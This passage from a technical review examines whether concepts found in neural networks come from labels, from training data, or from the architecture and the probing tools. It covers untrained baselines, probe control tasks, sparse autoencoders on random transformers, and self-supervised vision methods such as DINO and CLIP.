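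Training two of the poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce its outputs left them at about 7%. In another experiment, no pretraining statement connected the Americas with the rest of the world, and the models learned two separate maps. Fine-tuning on statements that connected the two regions did not merge the maps, and none of 25 runs generalised well enough to count as a success.

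These results support the claim that pretraining limits what supervision can do later, but they complicate the claim that data create concepts. All 278 models trained on the same statements, yet most did not form a map that supported generalisation. Chance determined which models did, so a data effect measured on one or two models could be misleading. Supervision also did more than select among existing concepts. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, and Yang and Park found that models with poor maps did well on these questions by reshaping their maps. Most of the evidence comes from this artificial world, but some comes from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Copying internal activity from a better training run raised its accuracy on questions that combined two facts from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% for a control that held the model close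 to its own earlier activity.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, describe the balance between old and new features mathematically. They analyse a simple two-layer network whose output is a weighted sum of its input features. Many sets of weights can fit the fine-tuning data, and training settles on the set with the lowest total penalty. For a small weight β on feature d, the penalty is approximately β²/(2s), where

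s = 2(1 + λ)(c + √(c² + b²)) + γ²

Here b is the weight that feature d had after pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the initial weights. The parameter λ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the first layer starts with larger weights than the second. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter resets the second layer's weights to γ.

When c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0.1, a feature with b = 1 has s ≈ 2.03, and one that pretraining ignored (b = 0) has s = 0.05. The penalty for putting a small weight on the ignored feature is therefore about 40 times as large. Fine-tuning will favour the familiar feature when either would fit the data, but it can still use the new one if fitting the data requires it. With γ = 3, the two values of s become 11.02 and 9.04, and pretraining makes little difference. Selection is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on how the network is set up. Anguita and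 colleagues identify four regimes, according to whether fine-tuning depends on pretraining and whether it continues to learn features. Starting the first layer with relatively small weights allows a network to do both. They also found related effects of initialisation in image networks and transformers.

### From some concepts to most

Finding that a fine-tuned model uses a direction already present in its base model shows that it inherited that direction. This is little evidence about the model's other concepts, and the usual methods make inherited concepts easier to find. Ward and colleagues looked for directions in the base model, so they could find only those it already had. Marks and colleagues add that inherited representations may be easier to interpret than ones learned in post-training, in which case researchers will tend to overestimate how common inherited representations are.

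Crosscoders are less vulnerable to the first problem because they can also pick out features that only the post-trained model has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to track how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features in that work were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers between dialogue turns.

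That small share supports the claim that most concepts are inherited, but it doesn't measure how much each feature influences the model's answers. A single refusal feature could affect the answer to every harmful request, while thousands of inherited features represent place names and punctuation. The new features also concern the situations that post-training deals with most directly, as would be expected if supervision creates concepts.

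### What should survive without the signal

If data create a concept, a network trained without labels should score about as high on it as one trained with labels, and well above an untrained network: m(X, ∅) ≈ m(X, Y) ≫ m₀. Image networks trained without labels should develop object detectors once the training method is good enough, and a probe should find an assistant's concepts in its base model. Crosscoders should continue to find few latents that belong only to the post-trained model.

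A network trained from scratch on random labels may simply memorise them, so a low score would be only weak evidence against this view. Random rewards given to a pretrained model are more informative. On this view, they should leave the model's concepts largely intact, and might even bring out behaviour that those concepts already support. Changing the labels should mainly change which concepts are strong and which affect the output.

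If this view is right, removing the relevant material from the pretraining data should weaken the concept more than removing the labels does. The strongest evidence against the view would be a concept that is absent from the base model across several training runs, appears after fine-tuning with informative labels, and stays absent when another copy is trained on the same inputs with uninformative labels.

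## The view that the architecture or the measuring tool supplies the concept

Both previous views assume that training produced the concept. A sceptic would first ask for evidence of this, because if random weights or the probe can account for the score, neither labels nor data are needed to explain it.

If the architecture supplies the concept, the measurement is about the same whether the model is trained with supervision, trained on the data alone, or not trained at all, so m(X, Y) ≈ m(X, ∅) ≈ m₀. To measure m₀ with a probe, researchers train a new probe on the activity of the untrained network, whose weights are random.

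Researchers usually randomise a network by drawing fresh weights, as at the start of training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, instead permuted the weights at random. If the weights come from a trained network, permuting them destroys their arrangement but keeps their spread of values, which training partly shaped.

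### Face units before training

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain's face-selective cells need visual experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in 100 randomly initialised copies of AlexNet. They used 200 greyscale images from each of six classes: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each position in each channel as a separate unit, giving 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class (P < 0.001). On average, 250 units met this criterion, or 0.58% of the layer.

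Noise alone would produce far fewer face-selective units. If units responded alike to all classes, about 22 of the 43,264 would pass a comparison with one other class by chance, and fewer would pass all five comparisons. The face-selective units also responded to new faces, and a classifier using 465 of them detected faces about as well as one using the whole layer. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, mostly classes whose images produced similar activity in the random network.

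Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied a stricter criterion, borrowed from brain imaging, and got a different answer. A unit had to prefer its category to every other with a t-statistic above 7 (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²), and the preference had to hold on a separate set of images. All 36 pretrained networks they examined had such units for faces, bodies and scenes, but none of 20 untrained networks met the standard. When they lowered the threshold to t > 3, some units in untrained networks passed it, but their preferences did not consistently hold on the new images. This was a harder test than Baek and colleagues' because the new images included bodies, scenes and objects as well as faces, while Baek and colleagues' new images were all faces.

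The two studies suggest that random weights can produce a weak preference for faces, but that a strong and general one requires training. The sceptic still has a point about probes, because they can combine many weak preferences into an accurate detector.

### Number units and a flawed test

Kim, Jang and colleagues made a similar claim about number in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). A summary by KAIST, the university where the work was done, attributes such abilities to the statistical complexity of layered random connections.

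Shortly before, Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had criticised a common test for number units. Nasr and colleagues had used it to argue that a network trained to recognise objects acquires a sense of number. Nasr and colleagues showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three styles that differed in the dots' size, spacing and shape. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity depended significantly on the number of dots (p < 0.01) but not on the style or on the combination of style and number (p > 0.01). By this test, 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer were number-selective. Zhang and Wu ran the same test on an untrained copy of the network and got 12.8%.

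They then increased the number of pictures for each combination of number and style from the original seven. With 20, the share of units that passed in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it reached zero. The untrained network's share also fell rapidly. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to report the number of dots, 68.4% of units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 pictures per combination.

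Zhang and Wu attribute the result to the small number of pictures relative to the number of units. But noise should make only about 1% of units pass at this significance level, however many units there are, and adding pictures wouldn't reduce that rate. A more likely cause is the second half of the criterion, which treats a failure to detect an effect of style as evidence that there is none. With only seven pictures, the test can easily miss such an effect. If this explanation is right, many of the units did respond to number, but they also responded to size or spacing, which the test detected once there were more pictures. The untrained baseline was enough to show that the original count could not be evidence of learning.

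Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, later reported units that responded most to pictures with no dots. Removing these units specifically impaired the network's judgements of zero. This is better evidence than a count of units because it tests what they do, but it doesn't by itself show that training created them.

### Random labels for the probe

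Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to test the probe, whereas an untrained baseline tests the network. In part-of-speech tagging, "walk" is a verb in "They walk home" and a noun in "The walk was long". For the control task, the experimenter assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it wherever the word appears, so "walk" might be tagged as a preposition in both sentences. The experimenter then trains the same kind of probe on these tags, using the same activations. Grammar doesn't help predict them, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

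*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

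The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones. It used its extra capacity mostly to memorise, so the 0.1-point gain is poor evidence that ELMo stores grammar in a form that a linear probe can't detect. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did little to widen the gap between real and random accuracy in tagging.

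High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded just by memorising words. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations identify the word, so its score on random tags reflects the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after getting an awkward result of its own. Its method, which uses prompts to draw linguistic information out of a model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

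*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. The ideal solution is just to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the control quite unlike the linguistic task it is supposed to match. One alternative is to score probes by description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* argues that this avoids the search for probe settings that selectivity requires.

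Researchers can also design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. They could therefore distinguish helpful from unhelpful states at the same position.

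These random labels serve a different purpose from random labels in a model's own training. For a probe with accuracy A on activations h,

selectivity = A(h, real labels) − A(h, random labels)

In a control task, the model is frozen, so h is the same in both terms and only the probe learns from the random labels. Randomising the model's training labels instead changes its weights, and therefore h. That experiment tests what the labels taught the model, whereas a control task measures how much the probe could have learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang also give each word one fixed random label, so the probe can memorise the rule, whereas shuffled training labels usually vary from example to example. A probe for tense might be selective even if the network's training labels had nothing to do with tense, or unselective even if the network learned tense from them.

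### Interpretable latents from random transformers

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns without concept labels, but it might still supply the concept itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders against an untrained baseline. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. One version had the original starting weights. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens.

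To score the latents, Heap and colleagues used an automated procedure:

1. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read text that activated each latent and wrote a description of what the latent responded to.
3. The language model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether they were the ones that activated the latent.
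4. An AUROC summarised how well these judgements separated correct from incorrect markings.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A further control replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and the score fell close to chance. The scoring procedure therefore gives good scores to activity that identifies words consistently, which a random transformer can produce, but not to arbitrary activity.

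In one randomised model, a latent responded to "Stark", whether in "Tony Stark" or "Starkville". In a model with its original starting weights, another responded to "trainers", whether these were shoes or people. Such latents are easy to describe because they respond to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a latent's activity falls on few distinct tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as would be expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it tended to stay lower and did not rise in the same way.

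Heap and colleagues offer the possible explanation that the inputs are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz + noise, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W(noise). This changes the features' directions but not which features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

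Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can fail to show a difference between what autoencoders find in trained models and in random ones. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare in the input.

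The autoencoder can also supply structure when the transformer is fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. Some versions had fixed random directions, some had fixed random rules for when latents respond, and some had directions that could move only a limited distance. Their scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using latents to edit the model's knowledge.

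Directions constrained in this way still have considerable room to learn, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes them as barely moving from their starting points. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the network's own features.

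Crosscoders have artefacts of their own, which matter when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

### What the text alone can predict

Even with a trained network and a selective probe, the probe may find only what could be learned from the input alone. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this in chess by training a probe on the raw board. For language, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a vector representing its content.

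Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to score how strongly each model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict these scores. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the scores for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The probes might have relied only on a task's topic, for example by predicting higher scores for maths than for harmful requests. To check this, they trained another probe to predict the same scores from the vectors of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on both language models predicted the scores better than the probe on the text encoder.

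Gilg and colleagues ran a sharper test by changing Gemma's preferences. They paired 500 harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics and gave Gemma the start of an answer to each. With no special instructions, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points above. With the text encoder, which had seen the same prompt, harmful tasks still scored lower, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

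This makes it unlikely that the probe was only recognising harmful content. But the encoder's difference also moved by 2.22 points, compared with 5.67 for Gemma's, so the wording of the conversation may account for part of the shift. In a separate test, telling the model to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The encoder is a trained network with fewer parameters than either model, so the models' better results show that their activity contains something this encoder misses, which a better encoder might capture. Since both Gemma and Qwen had been through post-training, the comparison can't show which stage of training produced the preference direction.

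### When the untrained score is high

A high score from an untrained model shows that training wasn't necessary for that score, but training may still have contributed something. For example, Hermann and Lampinen could already read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, so training had no room to raise the score.

Equal scores can also have different sources. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with a control that kept the trained model's word vectors but had random weights in its context-processing layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on the trained layer and 96.3% on the control. On random tags, it scored 65.2% on the trained layer and 75.7% on the control, so word identity was harder to read from the trained layer. Since the probe still tagged parts of speech just as well on that layer, it was probably relying on something else that training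 had put there. The similar part-of-speech scores therefore don't show that training those layers taught the model almost nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang also cite an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

Training can reduce one measure of a concept while improving another. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with an added class of faces. The trained networks had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones, but those units were more selective on average, and a classifier using them detected faces more accurately. When they trained the network on images with almost no recognisable faces, both selectivity and detection fell below the untrained level.

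## Does the concept appear when no labels are used?

When a trained network scores well above the untrained baseline, researchers can test whether it needed labels to learn the concept by training a second network with the same architecture, images and computing budget, but with a self-supervised objective instead of labels. Most published comparisons don't keep all of these conditions the same, often because they reuse networks that different teams trained on different photographs.

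### Learning from altered views

Contrastive learning works as follows:

1. The training program makes two altered versions, or views, of each photograph by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour.
2. The network turns every view into a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity.
3. For a view x, the other view of the same photograph, x⁺, is the positive example. Views of other photographs, x₁⁻ … x_K⁻, are the negatives.
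4. Training changes the weights to reduce

loss = −log( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(f(x)·f(xₖ⁻)/τ)] )

Here f(x) is the vector for x, and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

This loss doesn't use categories, and it even penalizes the network for giving different images of the same category similar representations. Suppose τ is 0.2, two views of a zebra photograph have a similarity of 0.8, and 100 negatives have a similarity of 0. The loss is about 1.04. If one of the negatives is another zebra, also with a similarity of 0.8, the loss rises to 1.34. Zebras can still end up close together, because pictures that look alike tend to belong to the same category. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) give this explanation for the categories they found in such networks in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function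 of visual category-selective regions*.

*Self-distillation* does without negatives. In DINO, a method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network learns to match a teacher network with the same architecture:

1. The program takes two large crops and several small ones from each photograph.
2. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher only the large ones.
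3. Each network turns its output into probabilities over a long list of slots, to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
4. For every large crop x and every other crop x′, training changes the student's weights to reduce −Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x′). The student therefore has to predict, often from a small part of a scene, the teacher's output for a larger view.
5. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's: θ_teacher ← λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_student, where λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training.

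The two networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops one slot from dominating, and sharpens the probabilities, which stops them from becoming uniform.

### Object outlines in attention maps

Caron and colleagues mostly used vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, represent each patch as a vector, and add one vector that summarises the whole picture. Attention weights determine how much information each vector takes from the others. In the last layer, the researchers kept the patches that together received 60% of the summary vector's attention. They compared this region with annotated objects using intersection over union, the same ratio as in Network Dissection.

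With patches 16 pixels wide, an untrained network scored 22.0. Training with ImageNet labels raised the score to 27.3, while DINO, which uses no labels, raised it to 45.9. Both trained networks learned from ImageNet photographs, but their training recipes differed.

The supervised network may still have represented objects outside its last attention maps. Caron and colleagues also tracked objects through videos by matching patch vectors between frames. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 and the supervised network 66.0, although their attention maps had scored 44.7 and 23.7. *Teaching Matters* (2022) examined every layer and found that the supervised network's attention matched objects much less well than self-supervised networks' attention in late layers, but that the results were closer in early and middle layers. This is plausibly because a classifier's last layers need only the category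 and no longer need the outlines. Even in DINO, according to *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026), information about objects is spread over many layers, and the final attention maps often highlight irrelevant regions.

*Teaching Matters* obtained comparable outlines without self-distillation, using a contrastive network and two networks that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

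### Categories without category labels

Prince and colleagues looked for units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with Barlow Twins, a method that also matches altered views of the same image. Then, using a procedure from brain imaging, they showed the network pictures from each category and tested which units responded significantly more to one category than to the others.

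In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four groups, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The average t-statistic of the selective units was 13.4 in the trained network and 6.6 in the untrained one. Only the trained units kept their preferences on a separate set of 400 pictures. This agrees with Dipani and Ratan Murty's finding that the preferences of untrained units don't persist on new images, and also shows that label-free training is enough to make them reliable. AlexNet trained on the ImageNet labels also developed selective units for all four groups.

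Prince and colleagues then trained a classifier on the frozen network to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and switched off one group of units at a time. Switching off the face units impaired recognition of different categories than switching off the scene units did. Across all pairs of groups, the correlation between the patterns of damage averaged only 0.02. The groups therefore carried distinct information that the classifier relied on, though the classifier had learned from labels.

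Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) come closer to the ideal design in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*. They trained the same ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, once with labels and once with a contrastive loss. Both runs used the same kinds of random image alteration. They then tested each network on categories that neither had seen in training. They averaged the network's vectors for ten pictures of each new category and assigned further pictures to the category with the nearest average. The ten labelled examples don't change the network's weights, so the test measures how the network already arranges the categories.

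Kataoka and colleagues did this for every pair of new categories, which gave them a table of the categories each network confused. They used the table to group the categories, then compared the groups with broader human categories, such as "large carnivores". They also compared the networks' errors with those of people classifying similar photographs. The contrastive network's categories resembled the human ones in both comparisons, so at least some of the relations between categories can be learned without labels.

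These results weaken the conclusion that Zhou and colleagues drew in 2017 from the scarcity of object detectors in self-supervised networks. Prince and colleagues used AlexNet, as most of the 2017 comparisons did, and looked at single units, so the improvement can't be due to a newer architecture or to a measure that ignores how the information is arranged. But they tested four broad groups with a statistical criterion, whereas Network Dissection counted matches to a much longer list of concepts. The newer work therefore shows that object-level units can form without labels, but it doesn't show that label-free networks have as many of them as supervised networks do.

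### Comparing networks concept by concept

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared three vision transformers: DINO, a network trained on ImageNet labels, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They did not choose the concepts in advance. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Each transcoder latent is computed from the input to one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of that layer and later ones. They linked pairs of latents according to how strongly one feeds into the other and how often both are active.

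In DINO, the strongest links were between early and middle layers, where many latents responded to colours and textures. In CLIP, they were concentrated in the deep layers. In the supervised network, they mostly joined neighbouring layers, and a "cat" latent appeared as early as the eighth layer. To check that the links mattered, Chen and colleagues neutralised the ten most strongly connected earlier latents for each of 50 categories. Accuracy fell from 76% to 62% in DINO and from 70% to 44% in the supervised network. Neutralising random latents lowered it only to 73% and 66%, respectively.

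This comparison is better evidence of how networks assemble concepts than of which concepts they have. Tracing a category starts with pictures of it and the latents they activate most, so it would produce a "cat" diagram for almost any network. The transcoders also capture attention only indirectly.

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) came closer to comparing the concepts themselves. It treated clusters of activity as concepts in four transformers with the same architecture, three of them trained on ImageNet. The four networks were similar in their early layers and diverged in later ones. Near the end, DINO and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, kept related concepts such as kinds of dog close together. The supervised network separated the labelled categories abruptly but placed related ones less consistently. But the clustering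 was also less reliable in that network's late layers, which may explain part of the difference.

Any such comparison also needs a baseline for how much networks differ by chance. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between concepts from DINO and MAE networks, both fine-tuned on bird photographs. Two DINO networks fine-tuned with different random seeds reached only 0.89. More than half of the gap between 0.80 and perfect similarity could therefore arise without any change of objective.

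### One photograph instead of a million

A concept that appears without labels need not depend on much data either. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, replaced the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet with the same number of altered crops from a single picture. They trained AlexNet on these with three self-supervised methods. In one of them, DeepCluster, the program repeatedly sorts the pictures into clusters and trains the network to predict each picture's cluster. In another, RotNet, the network has to tell how far a picture has been rotated. Afterwards, a linear probe on each convolutional layer tried to name the 1,000 ImageNet categories:

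| Training | Source images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepCluster | 1 | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| DeepCluster | 1,281,167 | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

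Training the first layer on one unlabelled picture worked as well as training it on a million labelled ones. In the second layer, one picture nearly matched label-free training on the full dataset, though training with labels was still almost five points better. These layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, and a single detailed picture contains plenty of both. By the fifth layer, the supervised network led the best label-free method by 14 points. The test favoured the supervised network because it had trained on the same categories, but Asano and colleagues concluded that more unlabelled images were unlikely to close the gap.

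Most of that gap has since closed without extra images. DINO used the same ImageNet photographs, and its ResNet-50 features gave 75.3% accuracy on the ImageNet categories, compared with 79.3% for supervised training. With a small vision transformer, the figures were 77.0% and 79.8%. Much of the 2019 gap was therefore due to the objectives and architectures of the time, so it was poor evidence that deep concepts require labels.

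### Human judgement in label-free training

A network can train without labels on photographs that people selected with labels in mind. ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the centre, and the collection has a similar number of photographs in each category. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that contrastive methods depend on this. Two crops of a living room might show a chair and a table, and the loss would train the network to represent them alike. Two crops of a typical ImageNet photograph show parts of the same object, so the photographer's framing provides information that a label might otherwise have provided.

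Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues tested the argument in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) by training MoCo, a contrastive method, on 118,000 pictures from each of three collections. The pictures contained an average of 1.7 objects in ImageNet, 7.3 in COCO and 8.4 in OpenImages. After fine-tuning, the three networks did about equally well at marking out and detecting objects. The researchers also point out that the usual crops nearly always overlap, and that performance stayed stable when they reduced the overlap.

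But fine-tuning uses labels and can repair a weak representation. Tests on frozen networks are better evidence of what label-free training achieved, and in those tests the choice of training photographs mattered. On CIFAR-10, which shows single objects, the ImageNet network reached 83.1%, the COCO network 77.4% and the OpenImages network 74.0%. On Places, which shows scenes, the COCO network came first with 47.3%, followed by OpenImages with 46.6% and ImageNet with 45.0%. Purushwalkam and Gupta are therefore right that object-centred photographs make object categories easier to read from the network, but contrastive learning also works without such photographs.

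Because the network receives only pixels, selected photographs count as data statistics rather than supervision. Human judgement still partly shaped those statistics, much as AlphaZero's reward partly shaped the positions it trained on. Making some ImageNet categories rarer than others hardly affected MoCo, but it doesn't remove this influence, because people had still chosen every picture for its category.

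The alterations also contain human knowledge. When a program changes a photograph's colours and the network has to match the two versions, the network learns to give colour less weight. Cropping teaches it to cope with partly hidden objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how consistently units responded to the same kind of object as conditions changed. MoCo scored 84.2% when the amount of occlusion varied, against 80.9% for a supervised network. When the viewpoint varied, which cropping doesn't imitate, MoCo scored 85.2% and the supervised network 89.5%.

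Asano and colleagues found that the alterations could account for nearly all the benefit of training on a single picture. In a smaller network, a probe on the third layer scored 54.2% on CIFAR-10 without any alterations, the same as in an untrained network, and 70.8% with all of them. Giving a supervised network the same alterations, as Kataoka and colleagues did, makes the comparison with labels fairer, but the data effect, m(X, ∅) − m₀, still includes the alterations' contribution. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports gains from cropping around objects instead of at random, which also gives the network rough information about where objects are.

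Labels can also influence a model through the choice of method. Caron and colleagues compared versions of DINO by how well their features predicted ImageNet labels. Removing the small crops lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9% with a classifier that compares each picture with its nearest neighbours. Picking the best of 100 versions conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the labels, whereas the labels contain about 10 bits for each of 1.28 million photographs. Such a choice can't teach a network what a zebra looks like, but it can favour methods that separate object categories, which makes it less surprising when those categories appear.

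### Captions

Captions are an intermediate case, less systematic than category labels. Unlike DINO, CLIP trains on captions, but its usual versions also train on far more pictures. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these differences by training both methods on the same 10 million pictures, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data, and giving the captions only to CLIP.

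Linear probes on the two networks classified ImageNet images about equally well, with 65.8% accuracy for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. On finer distinctions, CLIP scored higher than DINO for car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%), but lower for flowers (78.7% to 80.7%). When Liu and colleagues connected each network to a language model, CLIP also did better on questions about text in pictures (47.5% to 40.0%).

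Captions often name a car's model or quote a sign, so they may teach a model small details that matching crops of an image would not. Models evidently learned the broad categories without captions. However, Liu and colleagues changed the training objective along with the captions, so part of CLIP's advantage on cars may come from its objective.

Captions may also help a model group things that look different. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent in CLIP that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. It reports latents in DINOv2, a later version of DINO, for details such as crumpled metal but none for accidents in every style. The paper's explanation is that training on captions led CLIP to group these pictures. This is plausible but not well tested, because the two networks had different training data and a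 sparse autoencoder can easily miss a concept that is present.

### When the concept is missing

Training a network without labels gives stronger evidence when the concept appears than when it doesn't. If the concept appears, labels aren't needed to learn it, at least with those photographs and alterations, though a supervised network may still have learned it from labels. If the concept doesn't appear, the label-free objective may have been a poor one.

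In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe on a large DINOv2 network reached 90.2%, compared with 84.2% for a supervised network, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. DINOv2 and MAE were both trained without labels. Someone who had tested only MAE and the supervised network might have concluded that this concept depends largely on labels.

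MAE is not a weak method in general. Its attention maps in *Teaching Matters* matched objects about as well as DINO's, and in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) it was more sensitive than DINOv2 to the overall structure of a picture. Different label-free objectives favour different concepts, so a concept's failure to appear under one is only weak evidence about whether it would appear under another.

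### An experiment for a disputed case

Researchers could test the "accident" concept more decisively by training several copies of one architecture under each of four conditions: contrastive learning, self-distillation, reconstruction of hidden patches, and matching with captions. All four would use the same computing budget and the same large random sample of captioned pictures, gathered without searching for accidents. The researchers would choose each method's settings by its own loss on new pictures, so that no labelled test could influence the choice. Untrained copies would supply m₀.

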